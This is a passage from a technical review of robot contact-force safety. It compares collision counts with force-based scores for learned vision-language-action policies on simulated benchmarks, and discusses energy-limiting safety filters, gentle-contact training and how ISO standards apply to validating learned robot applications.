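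The upper end of the severity index also conflicts with the standard. Fan and colleagues treat 400 N as clearly severe because the standard doubles its limits for short contact, a choice they call a heuristic. But the standard still allows short contact at the doubled value. If 200 N were a limit for pressing, a knock of 390 N would be acceptable, yet the index gives it 0.95 out of 1. Most force violations on LIBERO are brief, so this conflict affects many of them.

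Fan and colleagues reply that their thresholds are "auditable simulator-side proxies". They took the numbers from outside sources and fixed them before testing any policy, and others can substitute different numbers without changing the method. When they added a rule, rescoring 600 stored rollouts with the new and existing rules took 1.3 seconds.

But a limit that can be checked may still be the wrong one. Fan and colleagues recognised this with the extra rule, which limits the torque in a contact. They took its limit of 87 N·m from the arm's data sheet, then left the rule out of the score because a limit for a robot's joint does not apply to a contact. The same criticism applies to the force cap, which was set for a region of the human body but is used here for contact with a cupboard.

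Instead of relying on one number, a scorer could publish the share of rollouts that exceed each force from zero upwards, separately for brief and sustained contact. Readers could then look up the share at 65 N for a face, 140 N for a trapped hand or 280 N for a free hand, and see whether the policies' ranking changes between those forces.

SafeVLA-Bench is also meant to cover damage to furniture and objects, but limits based on human pain and injury don't predict when that damage will occur, so they don't justify the cap as protection against it. A contact of 200 N may well break a glass or dent a cupboard door, but a score for damage would need limits measured on glasses and doors.

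## What a collision count leaves out

Every force score needs a limit in newtons, and any choice of limit can be disputed. A simpler score records only whether the robot hit something. This score is more practical in simulation because simulators detect contact more reliably than they calculate peak force. Several benchmarks for learned policies use such a score, with different rules for what counts as a collision.

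### Three rules for a collision

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 75 tasks, some of which put a simulated human hand near the robot's path. Each task file lists protected objects. If the physics engine registers any contact between the robot and one of these objects, however light, the rollout ends and counts as a failure. The *collision rate* is the share of rollouts that end this way. A separate rule caps the gripper's force on an object, but its description gives no value in newtons. In the paper's sample task file, the force cap applies to a human hand and the contact ban applies to a bottle of perfume.

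Cui and colleagues trained the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ on collision-free demonstrations and measured a collision rate of 2.7% among obstacles on a table. The rate rose to 6.3% when they rearranged the objects. With unfamiliar hands holding objects in mid-air, the rate was 12.7% after training on 50 demonstrations per task and 10.0% after 500. If both figures come from the standard protocol of 150 rollouts, they differ by only four rollouts, too few to show that more data helped.

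A policy may also have a low collision rate because it hesitates. In the tabletop test, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 58.0% of rollouts, and about 39% failed without a collision. In these failures, the robot often stalled, wandered until time ran out or picked up the wrong object.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Its score is the share of episodes without any collision, and an episode continues after a collision. The paper gives no force or movement threshold for a collision. The collision check in the benchmark's setup guide first finds the obstacle inside the robot's workspace, so contact with the table or a cabinet probably doesn't count.

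On this benchmark, $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes. A filter that corrects its commands near an obstacle raised the figure to 68.9%. The paper reports an average of 5.7% for another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, but the model's results on the four task suites average 11.3%. $\pi_{0.5}$ often succeeded despite a collision. It completed 57.8% of its tasks, so in at least 40.7% of all episodes it hit an obstacle and still completed the task.

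In *OmniGuide*, Song, Le and colleagues (2026) present a method that steers a VLA away from obstacles. They test collision avoidance on two cluttered RoboCasa tasks and count an episode as unsafe if the robot's body collides with fixed furniture at least once. Their headline result is a rise in the share of safe episodes from 7.0% to 81.0%, in tests of 50 trials each. SafeVLA-Bench, by Fan and colleagues, has a similar flag that triggers when the force between the arm and furniture reaches 0.5 N.

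These scores all measure the share of rollouts with at least one collision, not the number of collisions. Suppose a policy collides 20 times in 100 rollouts. If all 20 collisions happen in one rollout, 99% of its rollouts are collision-free, but if each happens in a different rollout, the figure is 80%. LIBERO-Safety cannot record a second collision in a rollout because the first one ends it.

The scores also cannot be compared across benchmarks. The collision rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ is 2.7% on LIBERO-Safety's tabletop tasks and 82.9% on SafeLIBERO, but the two benchmarks use different obstacles, training data and definitions of a collision.

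### Why force might change the ranking

A collision count treats a graze and a crushing press alike. The argument that this misstates the danger of a policy has four premises:

1. Harm rises with contact force.
2. Contacts differ widely in force.
3. Policies differ in how hard their contacts typically are.
4. Researchers can measure force well enough to correct the count.

For a given body part, contact area and duration, harm rises with force, but not in proportion. According to the curve Behrens and colleagues fitted for clamping on the breastbone, about 10% of workers would feel pain at 30 N, about half at 60 N and 92% at 120 N. Below about 15 N almost nobody would, and beyond 200 N extra force increases injury but not the number of people in pain.

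Simulated contacts also differ widely in force. Fan and colleagues found that in 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task suite, every rollout involved contact, counting contact with the object to be picked up. In the other 11, at most 7.2% of rollouts had no contact. But the force stayed below 200 N in most rollouts, and peaked between 200 and 500 N in more than a quarter of those on RoboCasa365.

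These two facts make a count a poor measure of how much harm a policy would do, but they do not show that it ranks policies wrongly. If a policy makes $N$ contacts and the average harm per contact is $\bar h$, its total harm is $H = N\bar h$. Suppose policy A makes more contacts than policy B. B is the more dangerous of the two only if

$$\frac{\bar h_B}{\bar h_A} > \frac{N_A}{N_B}$$

A collision count can rank two policies in the wrong order only if the policy with fewer contacts does more harm per contact, and by a larger factor than the contact counts differ. If both policies have the same mix of light and hard contacts, their average harm per contact is the same, so the count ranks them correctly. For example, if one contact in ten is hard for both, a policy with 20 contacts has two hard ones and a policy with 10 contacts has one.

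### Twenty light contacts and two hard presses

Suppose that in one hour policy A makes 20 contacts at 15 N, while policy B clamps something twice at 350 N. To compare them, assume that every contact presses on someone's breastbone, over an area large enough to keep the pressure within its limit.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 20 | 2 |
| Contacts above the chest's 140 N limit for pressing | 0 | 2 |
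| Expected painful contacts | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Expected painful contacts if the true forces are twice as high | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A has ten times as many collisions as B, but B is about nine times worse by expected pain, because one of its presses, at 350 N, is about 90 times as likely to hurt as one of A's, at 15 N. B's presses also exceed the standard's pressing limit for every body region and might leave a bruise.

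The last row shows how much the comparison depends on accurate force measurement. A simulator's peak force can be wrong by a factor of two. If the true forces were double the simulated ones for both policies, the policies would cause the same expected number of painful contacts. Doubling the force hardly changes the result for B, whose presses hurt nearly everyone in either case, but it raises the chance of pain from each of A's contacts from 1% to 10%. Both percentages are rough because they come from the tail of the fitted curve.

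The number of exceedances is more robust here. If the measured forces were off by a factor of two in either direction, A would still have none and B would still have two. The same error would change the counts for two policies whose contacts cluster around 100 and 180 N. Force measurements can therefore correct a collision count when the difference between policies is large compared with the measurement error.

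### Two measures on the same rollouts

Finding out whether real policies differ as much as A and B requires taking both measures on the same rollouts. SafeVLA-Bench comes close to doing this, but Fan and colleagues leave the 0.5 N flag out of their safety score because it "saturates on contact-rich scenes", and they publish no results for it by policy. In the RoboCasa365 tasks where the rule on force between arm and furniture applied, 35.6% of rollouts exceeded 200 N, so at least that share would have triggered the flag.

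Flagging any contact at all would be almost useless for ranking policies, because nearly every rollout involves some. It would flag 93% to 100% of each LIBERO policy's rollouts, whereas the share of rollouts with forces above 200 N ranged from 8.9% to 22.0% across the same policies.

Another of the benchmark's rules gives a more informative comparison. It tests whether a neighbouring object moved more than 5 mm, which is a reasonable proxy for hitting an obstacle. The table shows the published rates for four policies, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

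| Policy | Moved a neighbouring object | Exceeded 200 N |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.7 | 15.5% | 12.1% |
| Cosmos-Policy-2B | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 7.3% | 22.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | 5.8% | 11.5% |

Cosmos-Policy-2B moved neighbouring objects almost twice as often as $\pi_0$-FAST but exceeded the force cap less than half as often. With 800 rollouts per policy, both differences are too large to be due to chance. Across all 18 policies, the rankings by these two rates are almost unrelated (Kendall's $\tau$ is about 0.1). Sampling error accounts for some of this disagreement, because many policies in the middle of the rankings have similar rates.

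The two rules also flag different events. In LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot picks up a bowl among other objects, about 13% of rollouts moved a neighbouring object, but only 1.8% exceeded 200 N. Most of the high forces occurred in other suites. In these data, the rate of one common kind of collision is therefore a poor predictor of the rate of high forces. The published results don't include the number of contacts, so they can't show whether policies differ in force per contact.

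### A test with contact on people

None of these benchmarks compares collision counts with contact force when a robot touches a person. SafeVLA-Bench has no people in its scenes, and the published SafeLIBERO and OmniGuide scores do not include force. LIBERO-Safety has simulated hands, but in tasks that forbid touching them, contact ends the rollout before it can show how hard the robot would have pressed.

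Its hand scenes would still be a good starting point. A researcher could run about ten policies in them, let each run continue after the first touch, and log the time, location, duration and highest force of every contact with a hand. Each policy would then have a count of contacts and a count of those that exceeded the force limit.

To decide whether the collision count or the exceedances are the better guide, a researcher needs a separate measure of harm. The researcher could draw a random sample of contacts from each policy and replay the joint movements on a real arm against the standard's artificial hand. The volunteers' pain curves would convert each measured force into a chance of pain. Multiplying a policy's average chance of pain by its number of contacts per hour would give its expected painful contacts per hour. The better score is the one that ranks the policies more nearly as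 this measure does. If the count does as well as the exceedances, logging force does not improve the ranking.

Distinguishing a policy that exceeds the limit in 10% of its contacts from one that does so in 15% would take about 700 contacts from each, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Replaying them all would take too long, so the physical measurements would have to rely on a sample.

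### Where the count is the better guide

For some contacts, no force is acceptable. A robot that feeds someone or wipes their face may touch an eye, and the standard's 65 N limit for the face does not cover eyes, because its only measuring point on the face is the jaw muscle. If policy A's 20 light contacts were near someone's eyes and policy B's two presses were on a forearm, A could easily be more dangerous. Such contacts should be scored by the number of touches, with a target of zero, and LIBERO-Safety's rule against any touch suits them well. The same applies to a robot holding a knife, because the force limits do not cover blades.

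A count is also better when the force signal is too poor to use. The slow momentum observer described earlier would miss most of the force of a short knock, so a ranking by measured force would make a policy that slaps hands look gentle. The count would at least include every slap the robot detected.

Hard contacts are also rare, so their rate is difficult to estimate. A policy that averages two hard contacts an hour would, by chance, make none in about one hour out of seven. Light contacts are more frequent and might reveal a problem sooner, provided they have the same cause as the hard ones. For example, a policy that often misjudges the position of a shelf may graze the shelf many times before hitting it hard.

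### Counting contacts from video

If a real robot has no force sensors, an evaluator could try to count its collisions from video. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests how well vision-language models can do this. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, contains 2,940 simulated indoor episodes in which a person and a Spot robot share a space. A model sees images from three moments and must classify the robot as moving safely, hitting the scene or hitting the person. The physics engine supplies the correct answer.

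The best of the three models tested, GPT-5.5, scored 56% on a measure that penalises both missed collisions and false alarms and averages over the three classes. A human expert who saw the same kinds of camera view scored 74%. The models did worst on collisions with the scene, recognising 21% of them on average, fewer than random guessing would have. Wang and colleagues point out that no camera covers the robot's whole body and that a light contact leaves no visible trace. With only the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, the expert also did worst on collisions with the scene.

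The models also mistook between a fifth and a quarter of the safe clips for collisions. Suppose a researcher used such a model to check 1,000 clips, 100 of which contain a collision with the scene. The model would correctly label about 21 of the collisions and raise about 200 false alarms, so most of the clips it counted as collisions would contain no contact.

A model cannot detect a touch that the images do not show, although newer models may do better overall and continuous video contains more information than three moments. A video count is therefore likely to miss gentle contacts more often than violent ones, so it acts as a crude force threshold whose value is unknown. It may also miss a hard press against a rigid shelf, because nothing moves.

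### Reporting frequency and force together

How often a robot hits things and how hard it hits them are separate parts of the danger, so a benchmark should report both. Three results would cover most of what a reader needs: contacts per hour, the distribution of force per contact, and the number of contacts per hour that exceed the force limit.

Hourly rates make short and long tasks comparable. On SafeLIBERO, an average $\pi_{0.5}$ episode lasted 261 steps at 20 steps a second, or about 13 seconds, so the 1,600 episodes add up to about 5.8 hours. The robot collided at least once in 82.9% of them, or at least 229 collisions an hour. With the filter, the rate is at least 87 an hour. Both rates are high because the benchmark deliberately puts obstacles in the robot's way.

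A policy that moves slowly or stalls makes fewer contacts per hour, so it is useful to report contacts per completed task as well. For the same results, the minimum is 1.4 collisions per completed task without the filter and 0.5 with it.

The benchmark also has to define when one contact ends and the next begins. Otherwise, a finger that bounces rapidly against a button could add dozens of contacts to the count. One workable rule starts a contact when the force rises above 0.5 N and ends it once the force has stayed below that level for a tenth of a second. The benchmark also needs separate distributions for brief and sustained contacts, and for accidental contacts and those the task requires.

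From these results, readers can calculate the number of exceedances per hour for any limit $L$:

$$E(L) = n\,P(F > L)$$

where $n$ is the number of contacts per hour and $P(F > L)$ is the share whose force exceeds $L$. Suppose a policy makes 30 sustained contacts an hour, of which 10% exceed 140 N and 25% exceed 80 N. It exceeds the standard's current limit for pressing on the chest three times an hour. If a revision lowered that limit to 80 N, the same log would give seven or eight.

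## Policies trained or shielded to stay below the limits

Developers can use the force limits to change a policy's behaviour as well as to score it. They can add a filter that slows the robot whenever a collision might be too hard, reward gentle contact during training, or label finished rollouts as safe or unsafe and retrain the policy on those labels. The filter acts while the robot moves, regardless of what the policy has learned. Without one, even a policy trained to be gentle can still press too hard in an unfamiliar situation.

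### Limits on energy

A filter has to act before contact, when there is no force to measure, so many filters limit the robot's kinetic energy instead. In the standard's collision model, a spring of stiffness $k$ that absorbs energy $E$ pushes back with a force of $\sqrt{2kE}$. The standard allows a robot to transfer up to 0.49 J to a hand, which corresponds to about 271 N, close to the 280 N limit for a knock.

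*Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes energy limits as generally less conservative than limits on force or speed, but this depends on the contact. A filter that caps the total kinetic energy of the 9 kg arm from the earlier examples at 0.49 J limits the arm to 0.33 m/s. That speed is about right for a trapped hand, but the standard's formula allows 1.36 m/s against a free hand, because most of the arm's energy doesn't go into compressing a free hand.

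Benzi and colleagues cap the arm's kinetic energy with an *energy tank*, a running tally of how much energy the motors may still put into motion. The tally falls when the motors speed up the arm and rises when they recover energy in slowing it down. When it reaches a set floor, the controller scales down the motor forces. The arm's kinetic energy therefore cannot exceed the amount available at the start, and the controller does not need the arm's inertia matrix. They tested the method in simulation on a KUKA arm with a conventional controller.

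With energy capped at 1.6 J for chest contact, the simulated arm moved faster than the 0.29 m/s the researchers calculated from the speed formula. But the comparison is unequal because the speed is based on 140 N, the chest's limit for pressing, while 1.6 J corresponds to about 280 N, its limit for a knock. At 280 N, the formula would have allowed 0.58 m/s. The simulation also showed a weakness of speed limits. At one point the arm reached its energy cap while its gripper was moving more slowly than the formula allowed, because of the arm's posture and because some of its joint movements did not move the gripper.

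### How the SARA shield checks a motion

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, by Jakob Thumm and colleagues, presents a filter called the SARA shield. In every control cycle, it goes through four steps:

1. It plans the next small step of the intended motion, followed by a complete stop along the same path.
2. It calculates all the positions that each robot link and each human body part could reach in that time. The calculation assumes that no body part moves faster than 1.6 m/s, and it allows for errors and delays in tracking the person.
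3. Where a link and a body part could touch, it checks whether the robot could trap the body part.
4. It compares the link's kinetic energy with a threshold for that body part, type of contact and shape of link.

If every check passes, the robot takes the next step. Otherwise it follows the braking motion from the last plan that passed. The robot starts at rest, so it always has a stopping motion that the shield has already checked.

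A body part can be trapped against a fixed surface or between two links. The shield rules this out if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point on the link is moving away from the surface. If two hands might lie on top of each other, the shield treats them as one thicker body part and applies the lower of their two thresholds.

The table gives the energy thresholds for a hand and a chest.

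| Shape of the robot part | Hand, trapped (J) | Hand, free (J) | Chest, trapped (J) | Chest, free (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

The values for blunt parts come from the standard, and the others come from experiments on skin damage in animal tissue. Because the sources differ, a wedge may hit a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt part, and so at twice the speed, although a wedge is surely no gentler. The standard's values mark the onset of pain, while the tissue experiments tested for injury, so a robot can stay within the wedge threshold and still hurt someone.

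The threshold for the face is also doubtful. The shield uses the standard's energy value of 0.11 J, which corresponds to about 128 N at the standard's stiffness for the face. That is roughly twice the 65 N force limit, and the standard's force table does not allow doubling the limit for the head.

### Tests with a measuring device and a pendulum

Thumm and colleagues ran the shield on a Schunk LWA 4P arm. To test trapped contact, they drove the arm into a Pilz measuring device certified for ISO/TS 15066, and set the tracking data by hand so that the shield registered a body part at the sensor. They made five measurements for each combination of four contact shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 measured forces exceeded its limit.

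For the blunt shape, the researchers used the standard's own limits. They found no ISO force limit for sharp contacts, so they converted their energy thresholds into forces with the standard's formula. For a hand, this gives about 55 N for an edge, 87 N for a wedge and 128 N for a sheet. The measurements confirm that the shield keeps the arm's energy low enough to stay within these limits. They do not show whether an edge pressed into a hand with 55 N leaves the skin intact, because the device measures force, not skin damage.

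In the free-contact tests, the arm hit a pendulum weighing 1.1 to 6.1 kg, with energy caps from 0.1 to 0.7 J. The arm's effective mass at the contact point was 4.26 kg, so these caps correspond to arm speeds of about 0.22 to 0.57 m/s. The pendulum's energy, calculated from the height of its swing, stayed below the cap in all 145 collisions.

The pendulum result is weaker evidence than the force measurements because the paper treats the pendulum's energy as an upper bound on the arm's energy, when it is a lower bound. The arm may keep some of its energy or lose some in the impact. If the two have equal mass and do not bounce apart, the pendulum swings away with a quarter of the arm's energy, so an arm with more than three times the permitted energy could still pass. The paper reports that the pendulum's energy was well below the cap at higher speeds and suggests that the impacts were not fully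 elastic.

The shield slows the robot only slightly. The researchers recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws, then simulated the robot's response to their movements. With the shield and a blunt tool, the robot covered 92.6% of the motion it would have completed without protection. The figure fell to 82.3% when the shield treated every contact as if it trapped the person, and to 59.2% with a method that stops the robot before any contact.

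In all these tests, the arm followed a planned motion, such as moving between two fixed positions on a table. The measured forces therefore show how well the shield limits a conventional robot program.

### The same checks on learned policies

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applied these checks to two learned policies, SmolVLA and a *diffusion policy*, on a real Franka FR3 arm. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually turning random noise into a movement. The filter converts each chunk of actions into a continuous path and slows or stops the arm along that path if a check fails.

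Staying on the path matters because a policy trained on demonstrations performs badly in positions missing from those demonstrations. When the robot sorted blocks beside a person, the diffusion policy succeeded in 80% of rollouts with this filter, compared with 43% with a filter that pushed the arm aside. Many filters for VLAs still steer the arm away from hazards. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), for example, corrects the commands of $\pi_{0.5}$ to keep the gripper and the outer links of the arm away from a moving hazard, so it needs no limit on contact.

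The researchers ran each policy 30 times per task, with and without the filter.

| Task and policy | Energy limit (J) | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time above limit without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting beside a person, diffusion policy | 0 | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a hand, diffusion policy | 0.014 trapped, 0.265 free | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking a block from a hand, SmolVLA | 0.014 trapped, 0.265 free | 77% | 80% | 41% |
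| Feeding, diffusion policy | 0.001 | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With the filter, the policies never exceeded the limit. The limits are strict enough that an arm with an effective mass of 2.9 kg could move at only about 10 cm/s near a hand it might trap, and at less than 3 cm/s near an eye.

The time above the limit includes every moment when the arm had too much energy and a collision was possible, even if nobody moved into its way, so it is not a rate of harmful contact. Römer and colleagues calculated these violations from the robot's motion and did not measure contact force. For the feeding task, they used a printed face with a hole for the mouth in the scored rollouts, and a real person only in a demonstration. Their results show that a filter can hold a learned policy to a calculated energy limit without making it fail more often, but they do not show how hard the arm would press on a hand.

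### Gentle contact as a training target

*GentleHumanoid* trains a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to perform movements such as a hug while giving way to contact. The training takes place in simulation. It compares the robot with a simplified model in which virtual springs pull the shoulders, elbows and hands towards their target positions, and rewards the policy for moving as the model does. If a spring's force $f$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the model scales it down:

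$$f_{\text{limited}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert f\rVert}\right) f$$

A second set of springs imitates a person who resists the robot or pulls it by the arm. During training, the threshold changes every five seconds within a range of 5 to 15 N. The policy receives the current value as an input, so a user can choose the threshold later.

The threshold is a target that the policy can exceed. A separate penalty for excessive contact force starts 10 N above the threshold, or at 25 N for a threshold of 15 N.

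Even so, these forces are far below the standard's limits. The highest threshold, 15 N, is about a ninth of the 140 N that the standard allows for pressing on a chest. The 60 N/cm² that the paper calculates for a very small contact area is also within the standard's pressure limits, though above the 50 N/cm² that Behrens and colleagues propose for the abdomen. A real hug covers about 16 cm², which brings the pressure below 1 N/cm². The paper places this between a soft hug and a strong one, based on measurements of children's hugs.

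The researchers pushed the real robot's wrist with a handheld force gauge until the arm moved. This took a peak force of 24.6 N with a policy trained without contact forces and 51.1 N with one trained to withstand strong forces. With the new policy and a threshold of 10 N, the arm gave way at around 10 N in different postures, within a range of 5 to 15 N. In a second test, the robot hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors. The new policy's forces stayed steady even when the mannequin was misplaced, while the other two policies pressed harder or could not complete the hug. The paper reports that real forces occasionally exceeded the threshold by 1 to 3 N.

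These tests involved slow pushes and sustained holds. The threshold limits how hard the virtual spring pulls, not the arm's speed, so the results do not cover a quick blow. The threshold also applies to each link separately. If the shoulders, elbows and hands of both arms all pressed on someone at 15 N, the total would be 90 N.

A force target can also be combined with a filter. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to pick small objects from a person's open palm. In simulation, the policy received a reward for contact below 50 N and a penalty for anything harder. When the researchers rewarded only reaching the object, 52% of rollouts exceeded 50 N. Adding the force reward cut this to 13%, and adding rewards for smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand cut it to 0.2%.

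The policy then controlled a real UR3e arm in 360 handovers with twelve people. The wrist sensor always recorded less than 10 N, and less than 7 N in 95% of the trials. This is direct evidence that a learned policy can touch people gently. The participants may have contributed to the low forces, since they were told to be careful and sometimes adjusted their hands to help.

A filter also capped the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 J in every real trial, so the trials don't isolate the effect of training. The cap alone does not guarantee a force below 50 N, although the paper claims it does. Mulkana and colleagues assume a moving mass of only 0.93 kg, for which the cap allows a speed of 0.80 m/s. Even for this mass, the standard's formula predicts about 133 N on a free hand at that speed, and the arm behind the gripper adds to the mass. The measured forces were low, probably because the robot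 approached much more slowly than the cap allowed.

### Safety labels for retraining

Fan and colleagues used the verdicts of SafeVLA-Bench to retrain $\pi_{0.5}$ on the LIBERO-Spatial suite. They ran the policy eight times from each of 200 starting states. Of the 1,600 rollouts, 1,577 succeeded, but 202 of these successes broke a safety rule. They then paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting state, which gave 607 pairs.

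They then applied *direct preference optimisation*, a method that trains a model to favour the better example in each pair. Let $\Delta(e)$ be the change in the policy's average error in reproducing the actions of rollout $e$, compared with the original policy. For a safe rollout $e^+$ and an unsafe one $e^-$, training reduces

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left\{\beta\left[\Delta(e^+) - \Delta(e^-)\right]\right\}\right) + \lambda L(e^+)$$

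The first term falls when the policy becomes better at reproducing the safe rollout than the unsafe one. The second term, based on the error $L$ on the safe rollout, keeps the policy close to behaviour that works. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each effect.

On 200 new rollouts in simulation, the share that broke no rule rose from 85.0% for the original policy to an average of 90.8% across three training runs, while the success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. The three runs scored 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%, so the weakest had only seven more rollouts without a violation than the original policy. A single run that imitated randomly chosen safe successes, without the unsafe ones for comparison, reached 86.0%.

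Almost all of the 202 unsafe successes broke a rule because the robot moved a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm. Hard contacts are rare in this suite. The retrained policy has mainly learned not to move other objects, so the improvement is not evidence of lower contact force.

The method could use force labels, but it needs safe examples to learn from. In the LIBERO stove task, where at least 89.5% of every policy's successes broke a rule, about four in ten starting states would produce no safe success in eight attempts. Researchers would have to collect gentler demonstrations or run the policy many more times. Any errors in the simulated forces would also carry over into the labels, so a policy might learn to avoid contacts that are hard only in simulation.

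### Which results involve real contact force

The table compares the six studies.

| Study | Use of the limit | What controlled the robot | Real robot | Contact force measured on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzi and colleagues | Filter | Conventional controller | No | No |
| Thumm and colleagues | Filter | Planned motion | Yes | Yes |
| Römer and colleagues | Filter | Diffusion policy and VLA | Yes | No |
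| *GentleHumanoid* | Training target | Learned motion-following policy | Yes | Yes |
| Mulkana and colleagues | Training target and filter | Learned handover policy | Yes | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues (retraining experiment) | Label | VLA | No, simulation only | No |

None of these studies measured the contact force of a VLA on a real robot. The closest way to do so would be to repeat the filtered SmolVLA handovers with the standard's measuring instrument in place of the hand. The tracking data would have to show a hand at the instrument's position, as in the tests of the SARA shield, or the filter would not slow the arm.

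A robot with a filter that reacts only to people is hard to score in an empty kitchen. The policy can still hit a cupboard as hard as before, so the force score barely changes, even if the robot has become much safer for someone nearby. Retraining could instead improve the score in the empty kitchen without making the robot any gentler with a person's hand.

### What the guarantee assumes

A filter's proof of safety holds only if its assumptions do, and household work strains several of them.

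The shield calculates kinetic energy from a model of the arm's mass. Suppose it limits an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kg to 0.49 J near a hand, which corresponds to a speed of 0.48 m/s. If the policy has picked up a 2 kg pan that the model doesn't include, the moving mass carries about 0.72 J at that speed. On a trapped hand, the force would rise from 271 to about 329 N, above the 280 N limit. The energy cap also doesn't account for work the motors do after contact. In the tests by Thumm and colleagues, a separate force sensor on the arm triggered a reaction within 100 ms to limit sustained pressing.

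In the proof, the shield finds possible contacts by assuming that a person may move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction, but it judges the force by assuming that the person's motion adds nothing to the collision speed. At a robot speed of 0.48 m/s, the standard's formula predicts about 95 N on a free hand at rest, but about 410 N if the hand is moving towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The researchers point out that most work on power and force limiting makes the same assumption about collision speed. It is reasonable for someone who can see the robot, but less so for a child running through a kitchen.

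The shield also needs a measurement of the person's position with a known maximum error. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system in a laboratory. In a home, a bowl may hide a hand from the cameras, and the error then has no known maximum.

The assumption about contact geometry is the hardest to meet with a policy that handles many objects. The shield assigns each link a worst-case shape, so an operator who attaches a blunt gripper can use the blunt thresholds. Once the robot picks up a fork, those thresholds no longer apply, and the threshold for a trapped hand may fall from 0.49 to 0.02 J. The shield also needs a fixed map of every surface that could trap someone, but some of these surfaces move, such as a cupboard door that the robot is closing.

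## What the standard certifies and what a policy's score can show

Manufacturers cannot sell an arm already validated as a collaborative robot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 restricts validation to complete applications, because hazards are often unique to each application. RIA (2018), the US robotics industry association, had already warned in a technical report on contact tests that a robot with power and force limiting is not safe "out of the box".

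A force score describes a policy, which is only one part of an application. The score can't replace validation of the whole application, but it may contribute to it.

### The integrator's list of contacts

According to the *Risk Assessment* chapter of Universal Robots' manual, the integrator must assess the application before switching the robot on for the first time. The arm's safety also depends on the tool, nearby obstacles and other machines, which the manufacturer cannot know. Hartmann and colleagues describe the integrator's duties under the standard.

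| Clause | Subject | What the integrator does |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Characteristics of the application | Considers 22 kinds of task, from commissioning to disposal |
| 4.3.2 | Risk assessment for contact | Lists foreseeable contacts and analyses the type, force and pressure of each |
| 5.14.6 | Power and force limiting | Reduces the risk, for example with rounded edges or padding, and applies the body-region limits |
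| 6.3.3 | Biomechanical limits | Measures the force and pressure of the contacts |
| 7.5.22 | Instruction handbook | States the limits, contact areas and effective masses |

Suppose an arm packs jars into a crate. The integrator might list three contacts: the gripper landing on a hand at the crate's rim, a jar pressing fingers against the crate's wall, and the arm's elbow hitting a worker's shoulder. The integrator then measures each one. The arm repeats the same path, so the list stays valid until someone changes the program, the tool or the layout.

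Integrators choose the measuring points from experience. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that simulation could find the worst points and might eventually replace most physical measurements. Finding the worst points seems realistic already, because the simulator only has to rank them correctly. Replacing the measurements is much further off, because a simulated peak force can be half or twice the real one.

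### A program without a fixed path

A learned policy's motion varies with the scene and the instruction, so the integrator cannot simply list its possible contacts in advance, and trying every case soon becomes impractical. Suppose a policy can put any of 20 objects in any of 10 places, which gives 200 combinations. Kirschner and colleagues estimated that each measurement on a trapped body part takes about 50 minutes, so measuring every combination once would take about 167 hours. That would still cover only one of the paths the policy might take in each case.

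The instruction adds another difficulty. According to ISO, the standard covers intended use and specified misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. Someone who can type any instruction might tell a robot validated for cardboard boxes to cut the tape on one, which would put a blade in its gripper. An integrator could offer a fixed menu of instructions, but that would give up much of the flexibility that made a VLA attractive. The policy may also misread a harmless instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that such a mistake could send the arm into a worker's area.

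*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by learned models, describes STPA, one method of analysis that doesn't start from a list of contact points. STPA traces unsafe commands back to causes such as delayed feedback or a wrong model of the scene. This suits a learned policy better, but it cannot guarantee that the analysis is complete.

### Limits the policy cannot override

An integrator may not need to predict the policy's motions if other safety functions limit what the arm can do. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* concludes that VLAs in industry must work through certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), another survey, describes a common arrangement in which a vision-language planner selects from certified skills while low-level controllers enforce the limits.

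Commercial arms already have suitable functions. Universal Robots lists limits on force and power to reduce clamping forces, a limit on momentum to reduce impact forces, and a limit on speed. The 2025 standard requires integrators to protect the settings of these functions with checksums, so that nobody can change them unnoticed. Engineers can certify the functions because they are simple and deterministic. A common requirement is *performance level d*, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

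In the standard's collision model, limits on speed and momentum together are enough to bound an impact in any posture. An arm with speed $v$ and momentum $p$ at the contact point has kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}pv$. If all of this energy compresses a trapped body part of stiffness $k$, the peak force is

$$F = \sqrt{2k \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}pv} = \sqrt{k\,p\,v}$$

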